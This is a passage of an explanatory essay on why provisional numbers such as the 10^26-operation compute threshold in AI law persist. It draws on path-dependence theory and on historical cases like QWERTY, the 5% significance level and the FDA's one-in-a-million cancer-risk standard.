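# How arbitrary first choices become lasting AI safety thresholds

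## What is a safety threshold, and when has one hardened?

In October 2023, a US executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) required companies to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The figure was a stopgap that was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions to replace it (Federal Register, 2023). The order is no longer in force, but in 2026 California's AI safety law still uses the same figure to determine which models it covers.

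A safety threshold is a number at which a duty, a restriction or a decision begins to apply. AI safety depends on many of them. Lawmakers use the amount of computing power that went into a model to decide whether its maker must publish a safety plan. AI companies pick a test score above which they treat a model as dangerous, and somebody has to decide how many days the testing lasts. Engineers choose how strongly safety training affects a model's behaviour. Many of these numbers began as guesses, placeholders or round figures. Some later changed with little trouble, while others outlasted the reasons people first gave for them.

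### Why rules need a line at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity of interest with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever lies above it. Most risks vary continuously, as the study points out, and nobody has found a number of computing operations at which danger suddenly begins. But a duty such as filing a report either applies to a company or doesn't, and the company needs to know which.

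Other fields often use thresholds to decide which organizations a rule covers. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties. The bank threshold lets the Federal Reserve concentrate on a few large banks, even though a bank with $249 billion is not meaningfully safer than one with $251 billion.

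Every threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently, so that objection can't count for much against any particular one. It is more useful to ask whether the measured quantity tracks the danger and whether the line is in a sensible range. Bommasani and colleagues also ask how early the developer can know the value, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. A quantity can track the danger closely and still be useless in a law if nobody knows its value until the model is on sale.

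### What a threshold can measure

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by the quantity they use.

A risk threshold is a direct limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might require that a new system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This is in principle the ideal kind of threshold because it limits the risk of harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably for AI.

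A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A typical example is the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with such thresholds by 2024. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but risk also depends on other things, including how many people would want to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

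A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) above which the model or its developer falls under a rule. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. For the decisions themselves, they recommend that a company first state what risk it would accept, then work out which abilities would push risk past that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities.

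Training compute is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what a rule is about. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an indirect connection: compute correlates with a model's loss (the size of its errors in predicting data), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. As a hypothetical example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

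A compute threshold can therefore miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, although US government testing found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom ABC News quotes in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a crude filter is worth having. Heim and Koessler think it is, because developers can estimate compute before training starts, cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model, and a company that cuts its compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. These seem good reasons to use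 compute to choose which models to examine, but poor reasons to treat every model under the threshold as safe.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, by the think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

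Researchers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from counting the work that each parameter causes for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and then only the active ones count.)

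Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

That is a bit below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a seventeenth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to make both the model and its training text about four times larger.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

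These are totals, and people often confuse them with speeds. ABC News, for example, described the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and a separate one of 10^20 operations per second for the computing clusters that train them. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

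Compute thresholds also define "frontier model" in law. In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the membership keeps changing. California's law instead defines it as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many applications) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the rescinded order used the same threshold. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by Morrison Foerster, reports the same figure for Illinois, and New York uses it too.

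The two meanings diverge over time. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2025 will still be a frontier model under these laws in 2030, however ordinary it is by then. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months.

### What people mean by "arbitrary"

Critics of the American threshold called it arbitrary from early on. The word covers several different complaints.

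Sometimes "arbitrary" means that nobody gave a reason. The clause of the 2023 order that sets the 10^26 threshold includes no explanation for the number, though the drafters may well have had reasons they didn't write down.

In other cases there was a reason, but many nearby values fitted it equally well. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind an earlier bill with the same figure, argued in 2024 that the line excluded many models which, on the evidence at the time, lacked the ability to cause critical harm, according to ABC News. That is a sensible argument for putting the line somewhere above those models, but not for choosing 10^26 over 8 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. The choice of a power of ten has more to do with how people write large numbers than with how dangerous the models are.

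Even the choice between powers of ten was open. Heim and Koessler, writing in mid-2024, laid out three places for a compute threshold:

- Between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, above every model then known. This targets the least predictable systems, at some risk of missing dangerous ones lower down.
- Between 10^25 and 10^26, among the most advanced models of the day. Governments could then check the developers' own claims about models that may already have shown warning signs.
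- Between 10^24 and 10^25, below the leading models. This buys a wide margin of safety and puts burdens on developers whose models may turn out harmless.

The choice between these depends on how much weight someone gives to missing a danger compared with carrying out an unnecessary inspection. Measuring compute can't settle that question.

Finally, a number can be a pure convention, where agreement matters more than the value, as with which side of the road people drive on. Few safety thresholds start out this way, because their approximate value usually matters, but they can become more like conventions. Once several states use the same figure, a developer can do one calculation to find out whether it crosses the threshold in all of them. California's law gives some weight to agreement by requiring the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definition, to align it with any federal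 one as far as the law's purposes allow.

A threshold can be arbitrary without being wrong or hard to change. A guess can turn out to be a good choice, and even a carefully derived number can be wrong if the theory behind it is false. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) finds no strong technical basis for the current legal definitions. If that is right, it is evidence that the figures are arbitrary, but not that they do harm or would be hard to replace.

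### A test for hardening

Hardening is the process by which a number first set provisionally or by guess becomes costly to change, even after its reason has lapsed. People who write AI policy already worry about it. Bommasani and colleagues want thresholds that governments can readily update, "to avoid ossification", and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting California's law into practice, warn that governments which respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. A worry is not yet a finding, however. To say that a particular threshold has hardened, one needs a yes to each of these questions:

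1. Was another value equally defensible at the start?
2. Has the original reason lapsed?
3. Has the number stayed?
4. Does changing it now cost more than it would have at first?

Whether a threshold was arbitrary when first chosen has to be judged by what people knew at the time. If the evidence then pointed to one value, the choice was not arbitrary in the relevant sense, and it is much less puzzling that the number lasted.

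It is hard to tell whether the reason for a threshold has lapsed without knowing what the reason was. If the 10^26 threshold was meant to sit above every existing model, that reason lapsed in February 2025, when xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, according to the Center for Data Innovation. If it was meant to exclude models too weak to do serious harm, the fact that a model has passed it doesn't show whether the reason still holds. One would have to look at what models on either side of the threshold can do.

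A rule can change while its number stays the same, so looking up the number isn't enough to tell whether the threshold has changed. The order's clause on 10^26 doesn't mention fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. California's law counts fine-tuning towards the total, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out. Two laws with the same figure can therefore cover different models.

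Evidence tends to be thinnest on how hard a threshold is to change. Its survival in a statute isn't enough to show this. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally paired the 10^26 line with a second threshold of $100 million in computing costs. In March 2026, legislators kept the first but removed the second before it had applied to anybody. Comparing what a change required at the start with what it requires now would give better evidence. Under the 2023 order, the Secretary of Commerce could replace the figure after consulting a few other officials. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Changing the figure there takes more procedure, though this doesn't show how much resistance a proposal would meet.

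A number can also persist because it is still adequate. Heim and Koessler describe opposing pressures on a compute threshold. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing brings smaller companies over it and that experience may show the models above it are harmless. If these pressures roughly cancel, leaving the number alone is a good decision. An outsider would see the same unchanged number if it had been neglected or had become too hard to change. To distinguish these cases, one has to find people who wanted a different value and see what happened when they tried to get it.

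## Why do first numbers persist after their reasons have gone?

The typewriter keyboard layout is the standard example of a choice that outlasted its reason. Economists have argued about it since the 1980s, and much of the theory of why thresholds last comes from that debate. Some economists explain how an early accident can make a choice permanent, while others doubt that this often causes avoidable harm.

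### Increasing returns

In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine whose type bars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent the next six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming (David, 1985, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*). In 1873 mechanics at the arms maker Remington more or less finished the QWERTY layout.

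The reason for the QWERTY layout soon disappeared, because machines without type bars came on the market and had nothing to jam. Some of them had a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. QWERTY's lead was still tiny, with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States in 1880. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and the makers of rival machines began to offer it as an option.

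David puts this down to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and suited Remington's layout from the start. Offices needed typists who could use their machines, so as more of them bought QWERTY typewriters, more typists had reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices a reason to buy the same layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists' habits were hard to change, so manufacturers built machines to suit the typists.

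Economists say an option like this has increasing returns because it becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. The outcome is also path dependent, meaning that it depends on early events, including accidental ones, and not only on present conditions. David cautioned that one story couldn't establish how much of the world works this way.

### Arthur's model in numbers

The economist Brian Arthur reduced the idea to a model with two competing standards, A and B, and two types of adopter. The early version is in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and the better-known one is in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

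For example, suppose two types of people, R and S, choose between standards A and B. Type R values A at 10 and B at 8, while type S values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a standard adds 1 to its value. People arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever standard is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

The first R takes A. If an S comes next, A is worth 9 to that person and B is worth 10, so the S takes B and the score is level again. But suppose three R's arrive first. A now has three users and B has none, so the next S compares 8 + 3 = 11 for A with 10 for B, and takes A. Once A leads by more than 2, both types choose A and its lead grows with every arrival. (At a lead of exactly 2, an S is indifferent. Assume that taste breaks the tie.)

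| Order of arrival | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R R R S S S | A A A A A A | A wins for good |
| S S S R R R | B B B B B B | B wins for good |
| R S R S R S | A B A B A B | Still open |

Every row has the same six people with the same tastes, and only their order differs. Until one side wins, the lead moves like the score in a coin-tossing game that ends when either side is 3 ahead, which takes nine tosses on average. A standard with thousands of users may therefore owe its position to the first nine or so people who chose.

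The model also defines exactly what it means for a number to cost more to change now than it did at first. When A leads by 10 adopters, getting the next adopter to choose B takes a payment of more than 8 for an S and more than 12 for an R. Both payments rise by 1 with each new adopter of A. This is lock-in, in which no single party gains by leaving a standard, even if all would gain by leaving together.

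A and B are symmetrical in this example, so it hardly matters which one wins. In another of Arthur's examples, the worse standard can win. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but A gains only 1 for every ten users while B gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that, although B would be worth more than A if each had the same number of users, above 30.

All of this depends on increasing returns being large enough. If an option gets less attractive as more people take it, the two options share the market about equally and early accidents have no lasting effect. The two can also coexist if the benefit of extra users levels off. This matters for thresholds because the gain from sharing a number may be quite small. A company that has already measured something can compare it with two limits almost as easily as with one, but measuring the same thing in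 two different ways would take far more work. So increasing returns probably protect a method of measurement more strongly than the figure attached to it.

### Focal points

Arthur's adopters respond only to what others have already done. People who write rules also try to guess what others will do, which can favour some numbers before anyone has adopted them. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When Schelling asked people to name any positive number and try to match the others, two-fifths chose 1. People converge on such an answer, called a focal point, because each expects the others to.

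Bargainers often settle on round numbers. Schelling remarked that a car dealer who gives a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is practically pleading to be relieved of the $7.63. Someone who proposes a limit of 37 has to explain why it shouldn't be 36 or 38, but people rarely question a limit of 40 in the same way.

Even an odd-looking number also becomes focal once it is in force. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'*, argues that shared historical experience gives people compatible expectations, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. Two agencies that both dislike an old limit can keep it without discussion, but they have to agree on a specific new value to replace it.

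Focal points seem to explain well why numbers start out round and why small adjustments are rare. They explain less well why a number survives once somebody with authority wants to change it, because that person can create a new focal point at once by publicly announcing a new figure and a starting date.

### Political obstacles and veto points

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is more prone to increasing returns than markets are. Pierson adopts Arthur's list of their sources (high start-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner) and adds that politics is worse at correcting mistakes. A poor statute rarely has a competitor that could replace it, as a better product can replace a poor one. Firms can judge how they are doing from profits and prices, while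 the effects of a law may take years to appear and have several possible causes. Politicians also face the political consequences of a change now, though the benefit may come under a successor. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security with David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, Stockman reportedly saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem".

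Rules can also persist because the procedures for changing them are demanding. Pierson's examples are the unanimity requirements in the European Union and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage at which somebody can block a change.

Veto points can preserve a number that nobody would choose today. Suppose a limit stands at 50 and two chambers must agree to change it. The first wants 30 and the second wants 80. The second blocks any reduction and the first blocks any increase, so the limit stays at 50. It would also have stayed at 35 or 75, so the arbitrary first value decides the outcome. But if new evidence persuades the first chamber that the right figure is 60, both want an increase and one can pass. Veto points therefore preserve a number only when the parties disagree about which way to move it. If everyone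 agrees that a number is too low and it still doesn't change, something other than veto points is keeping it in place.

Some rigidity is deliberate. Lawmakers who expect to lose office may write rules that their rivals will find hard to reverse, and a government may limit its own power to change a rule so that its promise is believable. A company deciding whether to build something that takes five years has good reason to want a threshold that will still apply when it finishes.

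Pierson also gives a counterexample: the British government moved the country to the metric system, which a market would have struggled to do. Switching was fairly easy for each user, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together, which a government with legal authority can manage. Many safety thresholds look more like this than like a constitution, since changing the figure takes one line of text. If adapting to the new figure is also easy, a legislature may find it easier to change than Arthur's scattered adopters would.

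### Anchoring and coherent arbitrariness

Old numbers can also influence a single person who has nobody to coordinate with. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a spin of a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that saw the number 10, and 45 in a group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce this pull towards the starting value, which is called anchoring. A threshold review can follow much the same steps if reviewers first ask whether the present limit is too high or too low, and then what it should be.

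Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), looked for the same effect in what people would pay. In one experiment, also described in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, business students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar price. They said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $27.91 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the bottom fifth offered $8.64.

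The arbitrariness was coherent because the students' later prices made sense relative to the first, so each student seemed to have stable preferences. A set of thresholds could mislead in the same way. Suppose a committee guesses 100 for its first tier, then reasons carefully that the second tier should be ten times as high. The second threshold of 1,000 looks derived, but it is as arbitrary as the first because the committee has an argument only for the ratio.

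Later tests have found strong anchoring in factual estimates, but the effect on prices looks weaker. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested estimates such as the height of Mount Everest and found strong anchoring across 36 groups of participants. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very little effect on prices for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated an experiment in which people named their price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. The threefold difference in wine prices is probably near the top of the range for anchoring effects on prices.

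The anchoring experiments may not apply to regulators, because they study individuals who answer within minutes, whereas an agency has months, a staff and lobbyists on several sides. An existing threshold also usually carries some information about what earlier experts thought, unlike a number from a wheel spin, so staying close to it may be reasonable. Anchoring could well explain why proposed replacements are near the old value, if they are, but it is less useful for explaining why nobody proposes a replacement.

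### Compliance costs, copied text and lost reasons

Companies that have spent money on meeting a threshold often want to keep it. Economists would call that money a sunk cost, meaning that it can't be recovered and so shouldn't affect the decision. Pierson thinks the term is misleading here, because past spending can leave behind something that is still useful. Suppose a company has spent $2 million on systems built around a limit, and new systems would cost $1.5 million and be no cheaper to run. The company has a reason to keep the limit because it would avoid spending the $1.5 million, whatever it spent before. It may even come to like a burdensome limit if new competitors haven't yet paid to meet it.

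First numbers can also persist because drafters copy legal text. A drafter who takes a clause from another state's law saves work and can point to a precedent. After a few rounds of copying, one guess appears in several statutes and starts to look like a conclusion that several legislatures reached independently. The evidence on whether the first text becomes the standard is mixed at best. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) describes research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American state laws recognizing limited liability companies. The states converged strongly on similar provisions, but the first form of a provision wasn't particularly likely to become the standard one. So the fact that state laws on frontier AI contain the same figure doesn't by itself show that it became standard because it came first.

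People may also keep a number so that they can compare results over time. If an agency has counted the cases above a limit for ten years and then changes the limit, its new counts are no longer comparable with the old ones. David's 1994 article likens an organization's shared codes and channels of information to durable capital equipment, which is likewise hard to replace. If the agency kept the original measurements, however, it can often solve the problem easily by recalculating the old years under the new limit or publishing both counts for a while. The problem is serious if it recorded only whether each case was above or below the old limit.

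Finally, the reason for a number may get lost, and an official who doesn't know why a limit is 50 may leave it alone in case the reason still matters.

The keyboard debate itself includes a figure whose basis had gone missing. David's article repeats a US Navy finding that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would recover its cost within ten days. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubted the story, describe searching the Navy's library, the Library of Congress and the National Archives without finding the study. They eventually got a copy from Dvorak International, an organization headquartered in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. Scholars had apparently been citing one another's accounts of a report that few or none of them had read.

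### The case against the keyboard story

The Navy report was weak evidence. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen others given extra practice on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four. Some of the QWERTY typists had already improved during those first four tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that using the four-test average as the starting point was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, by a later researcher's account, ran this one.

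That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test in the mid-1950s for the US government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

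QWERTY had also beaten real competitors. Newspapers in 1888 and 1889 reported fast typists on several machines, including one who typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concludes that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative".

Groups of ten typists are small, and a test of experienced typists is weak evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Still, the evidence for David's claim that the industry standardized on "the wrong system" looks poor. The critique does not refute the weaker claim that a different sequence of events might have left people with another layout about as good.

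Home video recorders are a harder case for the theory. Sony's Betamax reached the American market about two years before its rival, VHS, and people who lent or rented tapes had reason to want the same format. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, show that VHS overtook Betamax anyway, mainly because its larger cassette could record for longer. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. In a 2009 laboratory study quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

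Arthur's model may predict more trouble than actually occurs because its adopters don't look ahead and nobody owns the standards. In the example where B starts at 4 and improves quickly, a hundred adopters would get a total of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which seems to count an eleventh group of ten.) An owner of B could therefore offer early users a larger discount than an owner of A could, and recover the money later.

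This answer is good for video recorders but weaker for law, because nobody owns a legal threshold or can sell a better one at a profit. Pierson makes this objection about institutions in general, and Liebowitz and Margolis largely concede it, writing that they are "less sanguine" about avoiding path dependence where law evolves from law.

### What would show a remediable error

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claims are separated, and Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

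- First degree: an early choice persists and does no harm. A person who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- Second degree: the choice looks worse in hindsight and is costly to change, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third degree: a better option is or was known and feasible, and people still fail to take it.

Only the third is a remediable error. The test is hard to meet because the alternative's benefits must exceed all the costs of switching to it, including administrative costs.

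Replacing an old limit might save $3 million a year for ten years, or $30 million ignoring discounting. If companies would spend $18 million adapting and the government $4 million making the new rule, the change would gain $8 million, and failing to make it would be a remediable error. If the number and its lapsed reason were the same but adapting would cost $35 million, the old limit should stay, even if everyone regrets it.

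Pierson objects that this is a test for policymakers, and that people who want to explain how a society developed should care about the second degree too. That seems right, and it also matters in practice, because a regrettable number that is now too hard to fix might have been easy to fix in its first year.

To show third-degree path dependence for a regulatory number, a researcher would need a specific alternative and evidence that it does better. For a safety limit, this probably means data on cases just above and just below both the current and the alternative limits. The researcher would also need dated proof, such as a consultation response or an internal memo, that somebody with the power to act knew of the alternative, and an estimate of the full cost of switching. A lawful way to make the change must also have existed.

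Comparing governments could help identify why a number persists. Suppose two governments start with the same number and see the same evidence, but an official can change the number in one, while the other needs a vote in the legislature. If only the first changes it, the procedure is a likely explanation. If neither does, the number may still suit both, or they may be keeping it for another shared reason, such as a wish to match each other.

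When an attempt to change a threshold fails, the opponents' reasons help show which mechanism kept it in place. If they admit that the old value is out of date but can't agree on a replacement, veto points are a likely explanation. If they object to the cost of adapting, one has to compare that cost with the benefit. The cost estimates will usually come from the companies that would have to adapt, and those that prefer the current number have an incentive to overestimate.

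## What happened to arbitrary numbers in other fields?

Models can show how a number might outlast the reason it was chosen, but we need historical cases to see what happens in practice. Five numbers have well-documented histories, one each from statistics, toxicology, central banking, export control and bank supervision. Their results on the four-part test for hardening are quite different.

### The 5% significance level

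Scientists who test whether a treatment works usually compute a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if the treatment had no effect. By convention, they call the result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05.

The 5% threshold for statistical significance goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. For data that follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard deviations about one time in 20. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, called it "convenient" to take this point as the limit, since 1.96 is nearly 2. The limit was close to an older rule of thumb of three "probable errors", a unit researchers often used to measure deviations. A probable error is about two-thirds of a standard error, and three of them come to 2.02 standard errors, or a p-value of about 4.3%.

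In a 1926 article quoted by PharmTech, Fisher explained the idea with a farming example. The advantage of a manured acre starts to look convincing, he argued, if twenty years of uniform treatment never produced a difference that large. He told readers who wanted longer odds that they could use one in fifty or one in a hundred instead. According to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the rival theory of hypothesis tests, never recommended a fixed threshold and left the choice to the investigator.

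Printed tables helped make particular values standard. *Statistical significance*, an article about research in medical imaging, describes how Fisher shortened the long tables that Karl Pearson had published, partly to save space and probably also for copyright reasons. A researcher with a hand-calculated result could then look up whether it passed 5% or 1%, but not its exact p-value. Statistical software removed that limitation decades ago, yet *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* describes reporting only whether a result passes a threshold as still common.

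The best-known attempt to change the 5% threshold is *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), in which 72 researchers proposed 0.005, or 0.5%, as the new default for claims of new discoveries. Their main argument is that a lower threshold would reduce the share of significant findings that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,100 possible effects, of which 100 are real and 1,000 are not, a ratio that Benjamin and colleagues think plausible for psychology. If the studies are large enough to detect 80% of the real effects, they produce 80 true discoveries. At the 5% level, they also produce 50 false ones, so 38% of the discoveries are wrong. At the 0.5% level, they produce only 5 false ones, and the share falls to 6%.

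To keep detecting 80% of real effects at the stricter level, researchers would need samples about 70% larger. Benjamin and colleagues thought the larger samples were worthwhile because fewer people would then waste money following up false leads. They also conceded that any particular threshold is arbitrary.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) agreed in *Justify your alpha* that a universal 5% threshold (or "alpha") is undesirable, but they called 0.005 "equally arbitrary". Nobody has good data on what share of tested hypotheses are true, so the calculation above rests on a guess. Benjamin and colleagues had also pointed out that psychology findings with p below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues tested that difference and got a p-value of 0.015, which would count as only "suggestive" under the proposed standard. They also worried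 that larger samples would leave less money for replications and for studies of rare patients. They proposed instead that researchers choose and defend a threshold for each study before collecting data.

The objection that 0.005 is arbitrary seems weaker than the others. If most tested hypotheses are false, a stricter level is better than 0.05, even though nothing singles out 0.005. A common default also lets readers see that the researcher didn't pick the level to suit the result, and justifying a level for each study gives that up. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, point out that classical tests assume a threshold chosen independently of the data. Even a partial switch to 0.005 can break this assumption, because if some journals require 0.005 and others 0.05, a researcher can look at the result before deciding which standard to claim.

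Neither proposal has displaced the old level. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, reviewed a decade of reform and found that practice had changed much less than advice. They cite an analysis of biomedical papers that report p-values, in which the share with at least one p-value of 0.05 or less has stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. That share could stay high even if everyone adopted the stricter standard, because a paper whose p-values are all 0.001 also counts. The same analysis found that reported values still cluster around 0.05, which is better evidence that researchers still aim for it.

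Besides the two camps above, some reformers wanted to retire statistical significance altogether. In 2021, however, a task force of the American Statistical Association defended p-values and significance tests as valid tools when researchers use them properly. One psychology journal banned p-values in 2015. Lakens judged that the ban did not bring in better methods and tended to lower the quality of the journal's papers, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* quotes an earlier verdict that statistical significance is "too familiar to ditch".

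Some fields use a threshold other than 5%. Particle physicists traditionally require about 3 × 10^-7. Geneticists who scan the genome may run a million tests at once, and at the 5% level they could expect 50,000 false alarms, so they moved to a threshold of 5 × 10^-8, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Lakens and colleagues note that this keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, so the new threshold is still based on the old one.

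The 5% level meets almost all of the four-part test. Other values were equally defensible, as Fisher admitted, and most fields still use the number. The printed tables are gone, but researchers still want a common standard, so the original reason has only partly lapsed. Changing the number would also be harder now than in 1925, because researchers have since built their training, budgets and sample sizes around it. It's less clear how much a new number would help by itself, and it may matter more to stop researchers from checking their data repeatedly until they get a significant result. Patra and Jha simulated studies in which the researcher checks the data 100 times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, and 37.6% of those studies reported an effect that wasn't there.

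### A one-in-a-million risk of cancer

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in American cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any that year. The scare nearly ruined the growers. According to Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), the department then asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of carcinogens were safe.

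Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan, replied that the question had no answer until somebody decided how much risk counts as safe. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), they defined "virtual safety" as a one in 100 million chance of cancer and called the definition arbitrary. No experiment of realistic size could detect so small a risk, so they offered a cautious way to extrapolate from the effects of larger doses. Kelly reports that Mantel, when asked how they chose the figure, said "We just pulled it out of a hat." The story is second-hand, but it fits the article, in which Mantel and Bryan wrote that their arbitrary risk levels "may change with circumstances".

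US law allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to livestock only if no residue remained in the meat, but whether a laboratory finds residue depends on the sensitivity of its test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore needed to choose an acceptable level of risk to decide how sensitive the tests had to be. Its 1973 proposal used a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million, and its 1977 rule raised this to one in a million.

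The research notes *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quote the FDA's reasons from its official notices on DES, which was a growth hormone for cattle. The FDA had concluded that the first figure was "unduly limiting" without much benefit to public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency admitted that it was hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and said that it had picked one in a million because it was more cautious.

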